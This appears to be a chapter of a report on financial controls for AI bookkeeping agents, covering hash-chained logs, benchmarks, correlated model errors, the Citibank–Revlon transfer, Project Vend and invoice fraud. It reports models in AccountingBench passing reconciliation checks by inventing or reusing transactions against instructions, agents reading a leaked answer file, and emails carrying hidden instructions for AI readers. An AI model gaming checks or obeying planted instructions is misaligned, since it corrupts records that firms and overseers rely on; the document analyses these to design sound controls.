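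The auditor's copy is essential because anyone can calculate a hash. A party that controls the whole log can alter r₁ and recalculate everything after it, and the new chain will look valid. The same party can delete r₃ and present a shorter chain that ends at h₂. The stored h₃ exposes both changes, but not a change made before step 4. The firm should therefore send the latest hash often, perhaps after every payment.

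A chain also can't reveal a record that never entered it. Jing's log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, and hashing the surviving records would not have recovered the others. If the software numbers each request before carrying it out, a gap in the numbers at least shows that a record is missing.

A hash chain proves that nobody has altered a record since its hash was stored, but not that the record was true. If the agent falsely reports that 400 boxes arrived and the software logs the report, the chain will preserve the false count.

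*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) addresses part of this problem with malha, a test in which agents look for errors in a synthetic Brazilian company's books. Each time an agent looks something up, the system records what the agent saw in a hash-chained receipt. The system rejects any error report that doesn't cite receipts containing the evidence, so an agent can't cite a document it never opened.

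There was no clear difference in the cost of mistakes between agents with and without the rejection rule. The two models in that comparison seldom raised false alarms, so the rule had little to reject. Most of their losses came from errors they had missed, which a receipt can't help with.

### AccountingBench and forced balances

In July 2025 Penrose, a research team, published AccountingBench, which tested whether language models could close the books month after month for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Over the year, errors accumulated until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

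Members of Penrose's team explained the decline on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread that the website frontpage has copied. They gave the models the company's list of accounts, eight months of past transactions, and tools to search the data and write programs. The model started each month in a new session, but with the books as it had left them.

In the first month the opening balances were clean, and the models could copy the treatment of similar past transactions. In later months, a model might start with a ledger bank balance that differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It would then tend to do nothing or make a rough first pass without removing duplicates, which left the next month's books even worse.

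The models also had to pass a reconciliation check, which required them to account for any difference between the ledger and the bank statement. Some passed it by inventing transactions or using unrelated real ones. One model, stuck on a discrepancy, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

Penrose had told the models not to game the check. A team member said that the instruction reduced the behavior at first, but that the models eventually ignored it. The team thought the errors looked more like reward hacking than hallucination. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the work it is supposed to measure.

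Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run may have been worse. Much stronger models have replaced the ones it tested, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The setup is still relevant because the models could write the entries that the check examined.

The same could happen with our boxes. Suppose the firm starts with $200,000 in the bank, and a software fault makes the bank send $48,000 while the ledger shows the approved $45,600.

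| | Ledger | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Payment for the boxes | −$45,600 | −$48,000 |
| Balance | $154,400 | $152,000 |
| The agent posts an old $2,400 courier bill again | −$2,400 | – |
| Final balance | $152,000 | $152,000 |

A check that compares only the final balances now passes, even though the firm has overpaid its supplier by $2,400 and its books show an expense that never happened.

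A reconciler who compares individual items would find a $48,000 bank payment with no matching ledger entry, and a courier bill in the ledger with no matching payment. So the reconciler should match payments one by one, by amount, date and payee, and shouldn't accept equal totals as proof. During the comparison, the agent that posts entries should be able to post only corrections that somebody else has approved.

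### Plug entries

Human bookkeepers force balances too. They add what accountants call a plug, an entry that makes two totals agree without any transaction behind it. One reader in the Hacker News discussion called the practice very common among bookkeepers, but that is only an anecdote.

A bookkeeper who makes up an entry to cover a $2,400 gap at month-end usually wants to close the books and go home, not to steal. She may intend to find the real cause next week. But her entry removes the sign that something is wrong, and if a colleague took the $2,400, it hides the theft as well as an accomplice's entry would.

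The comparison with agents therefore applies when a party has a reason to pass a check and can write the records the check uses, even if it has no intent to steal. Both conditions held for Penrose's models. For people and agents alike, the remedy is to assign reconciliation to someone who can't post entries and gains nothing from a clean result.

Similar behavior appears outside accounting. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that write more code than their developers can review, so that automated tests become the main form of oversight. The agents can see some of the tests and may write code that passes them without meeting the user's goal. *SpecBench* measures this with hidden tests that combine the same features as they would be combined in real use. A reconciler could likewise choose some of its comparisons at random and not tell the agent which ones.

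In some respects, an agent's forced balance is worse than a person's. A bookkeeper often labels the balancing entry as an unexplained difference or puts it in a suspense account, which temporarily holds unidentified items, so anyone who reads the books can see it. Penrose's models forced the balance with transactions that looked genuine, so a reader would have no reason to question them.

The amount may not reveal a forced balance either, because it equals the gap it fills. An entry for $2,417.36, say, looks like any other bill. Auditors can search for round numbers, such as those on the 27 false invoices that managers at Satyam, an Indian technology company, created in 2006. Every amount was a multiple of $5,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

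It's less clear why the agent did this, or whether it had reasons in the human sense. The remark about finding a historical transaction suggests that the model had identified the transaction as one that didn't belong there. But it is one remark from one run, and a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. It may also have lost track of which transactions it had already used. The firm can fix the control without knowing the explanation, though the explanation would matter for deciding whether a clearer instruction or a better model would help.

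A firm can also reduce the agent's incentive to force a match. An agent that can finish its task only when the difference is zero has a reason to make it zero. It is better to let the agent finish by reporting, for example, "$2,400 unexplained" and placing that amount in a suspense account that a person must clear. The firm should cap that account, or the agent could put every difficult transaction there.

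### Stated totals and recomputed totals

Later tests use different tasks from Penrose's, so we can't use them to estimate how often newer models force balances, but they do show related failures. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks that accounting professionals wrote about fictional companies at month-end. A model might find a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict the finding in its final journal entry. A reconciler that reads only the final entry would miss it. It would be safer for the software to save each discrepancy as soon as the model reports it.

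*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) measured a similar gap between a model's entries and its conclusions. Six models received sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from synthetic businesses. For each set, a model had to write journal entries that cited the documents, produce a balance sheet and report any contradictions.

They then scored the balance sheets in two ways. The first score counts how often the model's stated balance sheet is exactly right. For the second, ordinary software adds the model's entries to the opening balances and checks the resulting balance sheet. The scores below cover the 480 sets without planted contradictions.

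| Model | Stated balance sheet correct | Recomputed balance sheet correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

Four of the six models did far better when software added up their entries. DeepSeek's entries led to the right balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but the balance sheet it produced was right only 6.7% of the time. Grok's small gap is less impressive because it wrote only 40% of the expected entries. A firm can avoid this kind of error by using ordinary software, rather than a model, to calculate totals from the entries.

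Tumpati and colleagues also told each model where its stated balance sheet differed from the recomputed one, without revealing the right answer, and gave it one chance to revise. Three models with large gaps improved by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made them worse at reporting contradictions. On a smaller set with 23 planted contradictions, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 identified correctly fell by 52 percentage points, or about 12 of the 23. Qwen's share fell by 17 points. Gemini's fell by 13, or about three contradictions, which could be chance. This is probably because the feedback concerned totals. A model that had missed a contradiction received a list of differences to remove, so it tried to reconcile documents that couldn't be reconciled. This is a milder version of what happened in AccountingBench, and it happened without a month of accumulated errors.

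A firm should look for contradictions before it shows the agent any difference in totals, and save the results where later revisions can't erase them.

Like a hash chain, recomputing tests only whether the records are consistent, not whether they are true, so a false $2,400 courier bill would pass. To find it, somebody must trace the entry back to its documents, and the models did badly at citing those documents. Of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced the error by only 1.4 points, while removing irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. For our boxes, the software could attach the purchase order, delivery record and invoice to the entry, so that the model doesn't have to choose among hundreds of files.

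FinBalance used synthetic documents with clean text, which real paperwork often lacks. On the other hand, several of the models were small or inexpensive, and GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort, so the scores don't represent the best models available at the end of 2026.

### Agents or fixed rules as the checker

If the bookkeeper shouldn't check the books, the firm must decide what should. It could use a second agent, a program with fixed rules or some combination. The malha study of November 2026 compares these options in money. For each synthetic company, Theodoro and Theodoro calculate

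loss = expected penalties for missed errors + R$250 × number of false alarms

where R$ stands for Brazilian reais. The penalties come from Brazilian tax law, and for some errors the calculation also includes the tax at stake and an assumed 15% chance that the authorities audit the company. The R$250 is an assumed cost of staff time.

In the latest round, each method checked the same 60 company-years, whose invoices and receipts were poor-quality scans. In the table, OCR means ordinary software that turns an image of a page into text.

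| Checking method | Average loss per company-year |
|---|---|
| Basic rules that don't read the scans | R$12,768 |
| Basic rules plus an agent that can view the scans | R$7,458 |
| Stronger rules reading OCR text | R$4,514 |
| Stronger rules plus an agent that can view the scans | R$3,835 |
| Stronger rules reading OCR text from straightened, cleaned scans | R$2,059 |
| Stronger rules reading a model's transcription | R$682 |

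Adding an agent to the stronger rules appears to save R$679 on average, but the plausible range runs from a loss of R$95 to a saving of R$1,609. Despite the average saving, the combination cost more than the rules alone in 45 of the 60 company-years, less in nine and the same in six. Across all 60, the agent found nine errors that the rules had missed and raised 123 extra false alarms.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm costs. The nine extra catches saved about R$71,500, so with 123 false alarms, the break-even cost is about R$581 per false alarm. The agent pays for itself on average if each one costs R$250, but clearly doesn't at R$1,500, the study's alternative figure.

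The cheapest method used the model only to transcribe each page. Fixed rules then did all the checking and found 121 of the 123 planted errors. This method cost less than the rules plus an agent in 54 cases and never cost more. It also suits segregation of duties, because the model has a narrow job and someone can compare its transcription with the original page.

The result somewhat overstates how well the rules perform, because the program that planted the errors and the rules for detecting them used the same list of keywords. Theodoro and Theodoro therefore reworded some of the evidence so that the rules' keywords no longer matched. On these 30 company-years, with clean scans, an agent beat the stronger rules by R$7,514 on average.

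Most of that advantage, however, came from a date format that one extra pattern in the rules would have covered. The rules expected a delivery date with slashes and missed all 15 stamps that spelled out the month, while the agent found them all. Without this kind of error, the agent was R$927 more expensive, although the range included zero. Of the 45 errors that changed the wording but kept the meaning, the agent found 20 and the rules found none, so an agent can notice some things that nobody has written a rule for.

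Theodoro and Theodoro describe all these results as exploratory. Before the latest round, they had committed to treating it as confirmatory only if their own verification program found every planted error, but it found 121 of 123. An earlier round had a more serious flaw because the agents could open a file containing information about the planted errors, and they read it in most of the runs that the researchers examined. Even with this help, the two main agents did no better than the basic rules.

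They also retracted claims from earlier drafts that an agent with access to images of poor scans did better than both simple rules reading OCR text and the same model without the images. In the older test data, companies with more errors in their scanned documents also had more scans, so the number of scans could indicate which companies those were. Both advantages disappeared when that clue was removed.

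The study's scoring also had a loophole. A control program that knew nothing about the books got credit for 66 of 71 planted errors by reporting every type of error and citing every record that might be relevant. With each report limited to three citations, it got credit for one. A firm that judges a checking agent only by the errors it finds would reward the same behavior, so the firm should also count false alarms and require each report to name a specific entry.

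In the study's first round, the agents were told they could run the rule-based checks at any time, but in 38% to 42% of runs they used up their allowed steps without reporting anything. In later rounds, the system ran the checks automatically before the agent started. For our firm, this means that ordinary software should match the ledger to the bank statement every day, without waiting for an agent to start it. An agent can then investigate the items that don't match.

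### Testing reconciliation with planted errors

None of these studies compares an agent's books with live records from a bank. FinBalance and malha use synthetic documents, and AccountingBench checked entries that the models themselves wrote. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in an agent's books and check whether an independent comparison detects them.

Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that does this with records from brokers or blockchains. The nearest work they cite, TradeTrap, corrupts an agent's record of its own investments and other parts of the system. In one test, the tampering led to a loss of about 61%, and the system's usual safeguards did not stop it. TradeTrap measures the damage but doesn't test whether a daily reconciliation would have caught the false record in time. The survey covers only trading, and Ren and colleagues could read some studies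 only in summary, so a similar test of agents that pay invoices may exist.

Such a test would be simple to design for our firm. The tester would take a correct month of books, plant errors like these, and give the reconciler its own access to the outside records.

| Planted error | Evidence that should expose it |
|---|---|
| The ledger shows $45,600, but the bank sent $48,000 | The bank's list of payments |
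| An old $2,400 courier bill appears again to close the gap | The bank's list, which has no second payment |
| The payment went to a thief's account | The supplier's statement, which shows the bill as unpaid |
| The ledger shows 400 boxes received | The warehouse's count |
| An agent opened a card that is not in the books | The card company's list of all the firm's cards |

The tester would count the planted errors that the reconciler finds and the correct entries it wrongly questions. Ren and colleagues would also measure whether the reviewer can trace every later decision that relied on the false record. If the ledger wrongly shows 400 boxes in stock, for example, a purchasing agent may delay the next order.

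For the reconciler, they propose a design that fits the results from malha. Ordinary software keeps the records and compares them with the outside evidence. A language model sorts the differences and drafts an explanation in which every statement cites a record, and a person signs off on the findings. The model can read the evidence but can't change it, so the person can still see a difference even if the model explains it badly.

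## Hallucination compared with honest error

Segregation of duties rests partly on the premise that a checker can catch a maker's mistake only if the checker does not make the same mistake. This premise concerns accuracy rather than honesty. A clerk who misreads an invoice and an agent that invents an account number can both cost a firm money without intending to steal.

A clerk who pays the wrong account has usually miscopied a real number or copied the wrong one, whereas an agent that hallucinates has made the number up. Many account numbers include check digits, which are calculated from the other digits, so software rejects most typing errors. A colleague can find the rest by checking the invoice. A hallucinated number has no original to check, and it may happen to have valid check digits. The agent also presents it as confidently as a number it has looked up, while a clerk who didn't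 know the number would probably leave the field blank or ask someone.

The payment gate can still catch most invented account numbers, because they aren't in the supplier file. Other agent errors are more like human ones, and accountants already have controls for them.

### Errors and the controls that catch them

| Agent's error | Human counterpart | Control that catches it | How it can still get through |
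|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a payee or account number | A clerk mistypes an account number | The gate compares the account with the supplier file | The same agent wrote the supplier file |
| Pays the wrong amount | A clerk reads the wrong line of an invoice | The three-way match | The warehouse miscounted, so all three documents agree |
| Pays twice | A clerk pays the invoice and then the reminder | A running total of payments for each order | The second bill has a new number and needs no order |
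| Refunds or changes the wrong customer's account | A clerk picks the wrong John Smith | A search that shows every match or asks for another detail, such as a street | The search shows only one match |
| Books a payment to the wrong account in the ledger | A clerk records a repair as new equipment | A reviewer who knows how the firm treats such payments | The payee and amount are right, so the bank statement agrees |

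Fixed rules catch invented accounts, wrong amounts and duplicate payments fairly well, because software can compare each of these details with another record. Wrong customers and misclassified entries are harder to catch, because the payment can look valid in every respect but belong to another customer or category.

Some errors go undetected because all the documents match. If a warehouse clerk counts 400 boxes when only 380 came, the order, the delivery record and the invoice all show 400, and the firm pays $48,000.

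*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from a test with a fictional law firm. The firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case and wrongly recorded the fees as an ordinary expense instead of an advance on the client's behalf. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the list of client advances with the general ledger. Neither listed the fees as an advance, so both showed $0, and the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no correction. The model had found the attorneys' bills, but it never opened the document that authorized the firm to treat the fees as advances.

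### How often agents get the books right

That task comes from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark of month-end accounting work by the AI evaluation company Mercor. The main test has 160 tasks about ten fictional companies. Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and nine models attempted every task eight times.

| Measure | Best result in July 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, on average | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
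| Tasks fully solved at least once in eight attempts | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully solved in all eight attempts | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The 2.6% matters most for an agent that works alone. A payment sent to the wrong account is lost even if the supplier and amount are right, and a firm can't choose the best of eight attempts if it doesn't know which one is right.

Newer models score higher. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon as meeting 71.5% of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 70.4%, effectively a tie. Mercor had by then cut the test to 100 tasks, which may explain part of the rise since July. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

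These scores probably understate how well agents handle routine invoices. Mercor picked company tasks that three leading models had done badly on, and a firm's ordinary bills are easier. But the benchmark leaves out any task that requires asking a person a question, so it doesn't test whether an agent knows when to ask. Knowing when to ask would prevent many of the errors that start with a missing detail.

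Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. None of the failures came from misusing a tool. Reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, often after the model had found the right documents. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose. The release needed the donor's written authorization, but the model accepted a report by the program's director instead. An employee might make the same mistake by accepting a colleague's remark in place of a manager's signature. A gate could prevent it by requiring a document signed by the donor, because a program can check who signed a document more reliably than it can judge what a report implies.

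Misclassified entries are common even when the numbers are right. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models the evidence for 118 real cryptocurrency transactions and asked for the entries that seven organizations had posted. The models got the amounts right 97.8% of the time but chose the correct main account only 56.3% of the time. These averages use each model's best-scoring attempt out of three, so a typical attempt would do worse.

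Models struggle to choose the right account partly because there are so many. A typical task listed 569, and the right one could depend on which trading strategy the money belonged to. Cryptocurrency transactions are also harder to classify than ordinary purchases such as cardboard boxes. The answer key records what each organization did, so an answer marked wrong might sometimes have been defensible. The difference in accuracy between amounts and accounts still matters for control design, because a bank reconciliation checks the amounts, which models usually get right, and not the classifications, which they often get wrong.

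### The wrong customer's account

Suppose a customer called Sophia Silva asks an airline's AI agent to cancel her reservation. The agent searches for her name, finds one reservation and cancels it. If two customers have that name, it may have cancelled the wrong reservation.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models on requests like this. They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking which record the user meant.

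| What the search returned | Earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always looked up the second record when the search result mentioned it. When it didn't, they nearly always went ahead without checking for another record, because the result looked the same as one from a search with a single match.

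Better models alone can't fix this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes one match from two, it will act before asking anyone just as often in both cases. The proof applies to any agent, including a checker. If the maker and the checker use the same faulty search, both will accept the same wrong customer, even if they run on models from different companies.

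The error also occurs in longer conversations. In a standard test of customer-service agents, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that returned an account only if the customer's street also matched solved most of the problem. The agents then completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, provided the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

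A refund to the wrong Sophia Silva would be hard to find later, because the account is real, the amount is right, and the ledger agrees with the bank. The firm would probably learn of it only when the Sophia Silva who was owed the money complained.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

*In re Citibank* (2022), a Second Circuit appeals court opinion, describes how three people approved a transfer of about $900 million from Citibank that none of them meant to send. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it was trying to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest.

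In the bank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, and to direct the principal of $894 million to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. The software sent every payment out by wire unless an employee entered the wash account in three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

Citibank's "six-eye" review required a maker, a checker and an approver for each of these transactions. The maker filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. The checker reviewed his work and told the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed." All three believed, contrary to the bank's manual, that filling in one field was enough.

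The software then showed the checker a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give an amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked yes to continue. Afterwards the maker collected screenshots that showed $894 million as paid. He saw nothing wrong with them because he thought the money had gone to the wash account.

The duties were properly separated. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor based in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. But all three looked at the same settings and applied the same false rule. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would also have approved the payment.

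The next morning, the checker compared the payments the bank had expected to make with the money that had moved, and soon found the error. Segregation of duties would normally keep him from reconciling a transaction he had approved. He was still able to find the error because the record of what had left the bank didn't depend on what he believed about the three fields. He and the approver first suspected a software fault.

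The reconciliation came too late to stop the payment. Some lenders' representatives returned about $385 million, but others refused to return about $500 million. Citibank lost at trial and didn't win its appeal until September 2022.

Revlon had sent Citibank only $7.8 million, enough to cover the interest, but the outgoing payments totaled about $902 million. A simple rule that blocked payments totaling more than the money received could have stopped the transfer.

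Agents could come to share a false belief in a similar way. If a payment service changes what a setting means, a maker and a checker that both rely on the old documentation will agree on the wrong setting. Unlike Citibank's staff, they could repeat the mistake on every payment until someone looked at the bank's records.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a version of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic named the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius.

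Anthropic reported that in the first phase, when customers paid through Venmo, Claudius for a time told them to send their money to an account it had hallucinated. A gate on outgoing payments would have missed this, because the money came from customers and never reached the shop. Reconciling sales with receipts would have shown the loss but not prevented it. It would be safer for ordinary software to put the account number into every payment request, so that the model never has to write it. The tool for creating payment links that Claudius received in the second phase can do this.

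Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop also had a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that it had to approve all financial decisions. Claudius often asked to treat customers leniently, such as with a discount. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts fell by about 80% after the supervisor arrived, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Some of the refunds may have been deserved, so we can't tell from the approval rate how many decisions were wrong. Anthropic judged that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its supervisor.

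Anthropic noted that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it attributed to both agents running on the same model. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The approval step did not catch the problem because neither the maker nor the approver knew about the law.

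Procedures helped more than supervision. Claudius gave more realistic quotes after Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. These agents ran on models from 2025, so current agents probably make fewer such mistakes, but two copies of a newer model would still share the same gaps in knowledge.

### The chance that both parties err

Suppose the maker gets a share p of invoices wrong, and the checker would get the same share wrong if it worked alone. The correlation ρ measures how much their errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always fail on the same invoices. The probability that both get a particular invoice wrong is

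P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared causes, such as the same training or the same ambiguous invoice. With p = 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Both err, per 10,000 invoices | Maker's errors that the checker avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 88% |
| 0.35 | 73 | 64% |
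| 0.5 | 102 | 49% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a firm can overestimate the value of a second check. A firm that assumes errors are independent expects 4 shared errors in 10,000 invoices, but the expected number is 102 if the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5.

The formula gives an upper limit on the wrong payments that get through, because when both models are wrong, the payment passes only if their answers match. If the maker wrongly calculates $48,000 and the checker wrongly calculates $46,500, the firm knows to look again because the amounts differ. We therefore need to know how often two models fail on the same item, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

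The APEX-Accounting results allow a rough estimate of how often models fail together. Claude Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark solved 18 that Fable never did. Given each model's total, both solved about 16 of the 160 tasks and both failed about 110, so the correlation between their failures is about 0.35. This counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Tasks too difficult for any model raise the correlation, and a firm's difficult invoices would do the same.

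*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often they give the same wrong answer. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when from different developers.

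In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models could therefore have a lower error rate p but a higher error correlation ρ. For example, if p halved from 2% to 1% but ρ doubled from 0.35 to 0.7, the number of invoices that both agents get wrong would fall only from about 73 to 70 in 10,000.

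Different models have also made the same errors in accounting tests. On a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the new lease's floor area as the company's total. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted an incorrect cost difference from the same source.

A checker can also fail by favoring work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Neither result comes from invoices, where an answer is often plainly right or wrong. The bias is more likely to matter for decisions that need judgment, such as which account an expense belongs in or whether a supplier's explanation makes sense.

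### Ways to avoid shared mistakes

Using a different model as the checker is the most obvious remedy, and it helps to some extent. Grok 4.5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code each fully solved ten APEX-Accounting tasks that Claude Fable 5 never did, even though their average scores were at least 13 points lower. But on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded in any of its eight attempts, so a checker from the same group wouldn't have helped.

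A checker can be less accurate than the maker and still be a better choice than a copy of it. If the checker's error rate is q, the formula becomes

P(both err) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the maker errs on 2% of invoices. A copy of it used as the checker, with an error correlation of 0.5, would share the maker's error on 102 invoices in 10,000. A different model that errs on 5% of invoices, but with an error correlation of only 0.1, would share 41. However, the different model would raise more false alarms. It would be wrong about 459 invoices that the maker got right, compared with 98 for the copy, and somebody would have to look into each of them.

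A firm can also run the same model twice and compare the answers. Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of the APEX-Accounting tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 2.6% every time, so Muse Spark was right in some attempts and wrong in others on at least 18.9% of the tasks. A second run could expose many of these errors because the two answers would differ, but it can't expose an error that the model repeats in every run.

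It takes little effort to hide the maker's reasoning from the checker, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewer for coding agents. The checker can work out the payable amount before seeing the maker's figure. This wouldn't have prevented Citibank's error, because all three employees already held the same false belief.

The tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a firm shouldn't hide everything the maker says. Adding the false statement "There is only one" to a request raised the share of earlier agents' runs that went ahead from 65% to 78%, even though the search had counted two matches. But agents went ahead less often when the false claim was about the record already in view. For example, a user asked an agent to deactivate an employee's account and said that she had no projects, while her record showed one. Agents went ahead in 67% of runs without such a claim and in 28% with one.

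The maker might usefully tell the checker "The warehouse received 400 boxes" if the checker has the warehouse's count of 380. But the maker shouldn't tell it "No other supplier has this name" unless the checker can run a search that would find any such supplier.

Fresh evidence is a stronger remedy because it can expose an error that both parties would otherwise make. At Citibank, the employee who had approved the transfer found the mistake himself once he looked at different records. The street check also works because it adds a detail that the faulty search left out. A firm with two copies of one model should therefore give the checker its own access to outside records before paying for a second model that reads the same invoice.

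Fixed rules don't hallucinate, but a programmer's mistake in a rule affects every payment it covers, and a rule can check for the wrong thing. Citibank's warning appeared as designed, but it showed the checker only that money would leave the bank, which he already knew. A useful warning would have shown him the amount.

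## Manipulation compared with deceived employees

Citibank's three employees shared a false belief by accident, but an attacker can deliberately produce the same result by showing every party the same false evidence. Segregation of duties protects against this only if a single deception doesn't fool everyone. The email about the box supplier's new bank account is a good test of whether it would.

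### Supplier impersonation and the call-back

In supplier-impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a company the victim already pays and asks for future payments to go to a new account. Some write from an address that looks like the supplier's. Others break into the supplier's mailbox, so they can quote real order numbers and reply within an existing conversation. The three-way match doesn't detect the fraud because the order, the goods and the price are real.

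The FBI counts this under business email compromise, a category that also includes fake payment requests from a company's own executives. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 such complaints in 2025, and only investment fraud cost victims more (IC3, 2026). The law firm Adams and Reese puts the 2025 losses at $3.046 billion (about $123,000 per complaint), up from $2.77 billion in 2024. CyberScoop reports that victims sent most of the money by wire transfer.

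The classic control is the call-back. Before anyone changes the account on file, an employee phones the supplier and asks whether the change is real. The details matter:

- The phone number comes from the supplier file or an old contract. If it came from the email, the criminal would answer.
- The employee asks the supplier to read out the new account number, because a busy person may say yes to a number without checking it.
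- The person who received the email doesn't make the call.
- The phone number on file has the same protection as the account number. Otherwise a criminal can send a new phone number in March and a new bank account in April.

Calling the supplier works because it brings in evidence that the criminal doesn't control. One employee who calls is more likely to find the fraud than three who study the email, especially if the email came from the supplier's real mailbox.

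An agent could arrange a call-back, or even make the call with a voice model. Ordinary software should still supply the phone number, since a model that has just read the email may use the number in it.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to be from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but was reassured by a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million), and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

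The employee had looked for confirmation and apparently got it from several people. But the criminals had set up the call, so all those people amounted to one source. Phoning the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud. A second approver who joined the same video call would have added very little protection.

Criminals now use AI for many kinds of fraud. IC3's 2025 report, the first to count AI-related complaints separately, recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger payments. In these cases AI helps the attacker. When an AI agent is the target, the attack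 has some features that an attack on an employee lacks.

### What changes when an agent reads the email

An employee treats a supplier's email as evidence she may or may not believe, and she knows the supplier can't give her orders. An agent may obey an instruction planted in the same email. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an old weakness of computers, which store programs and data in the same memory, so outside data can end up running as a program.

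Some criminals already write emails to manipulate both people and AI agents. On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed a set of fake invoices for around $88,000, aimed mostly at financial controllers. The emails offered a discount that was about to expire and included invented earlier messages. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that they also contained instructions that a person couldn't see but an email-reading agent could.

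Attackers can also try again at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, a thousand emails have a 63% chance of at least one success.

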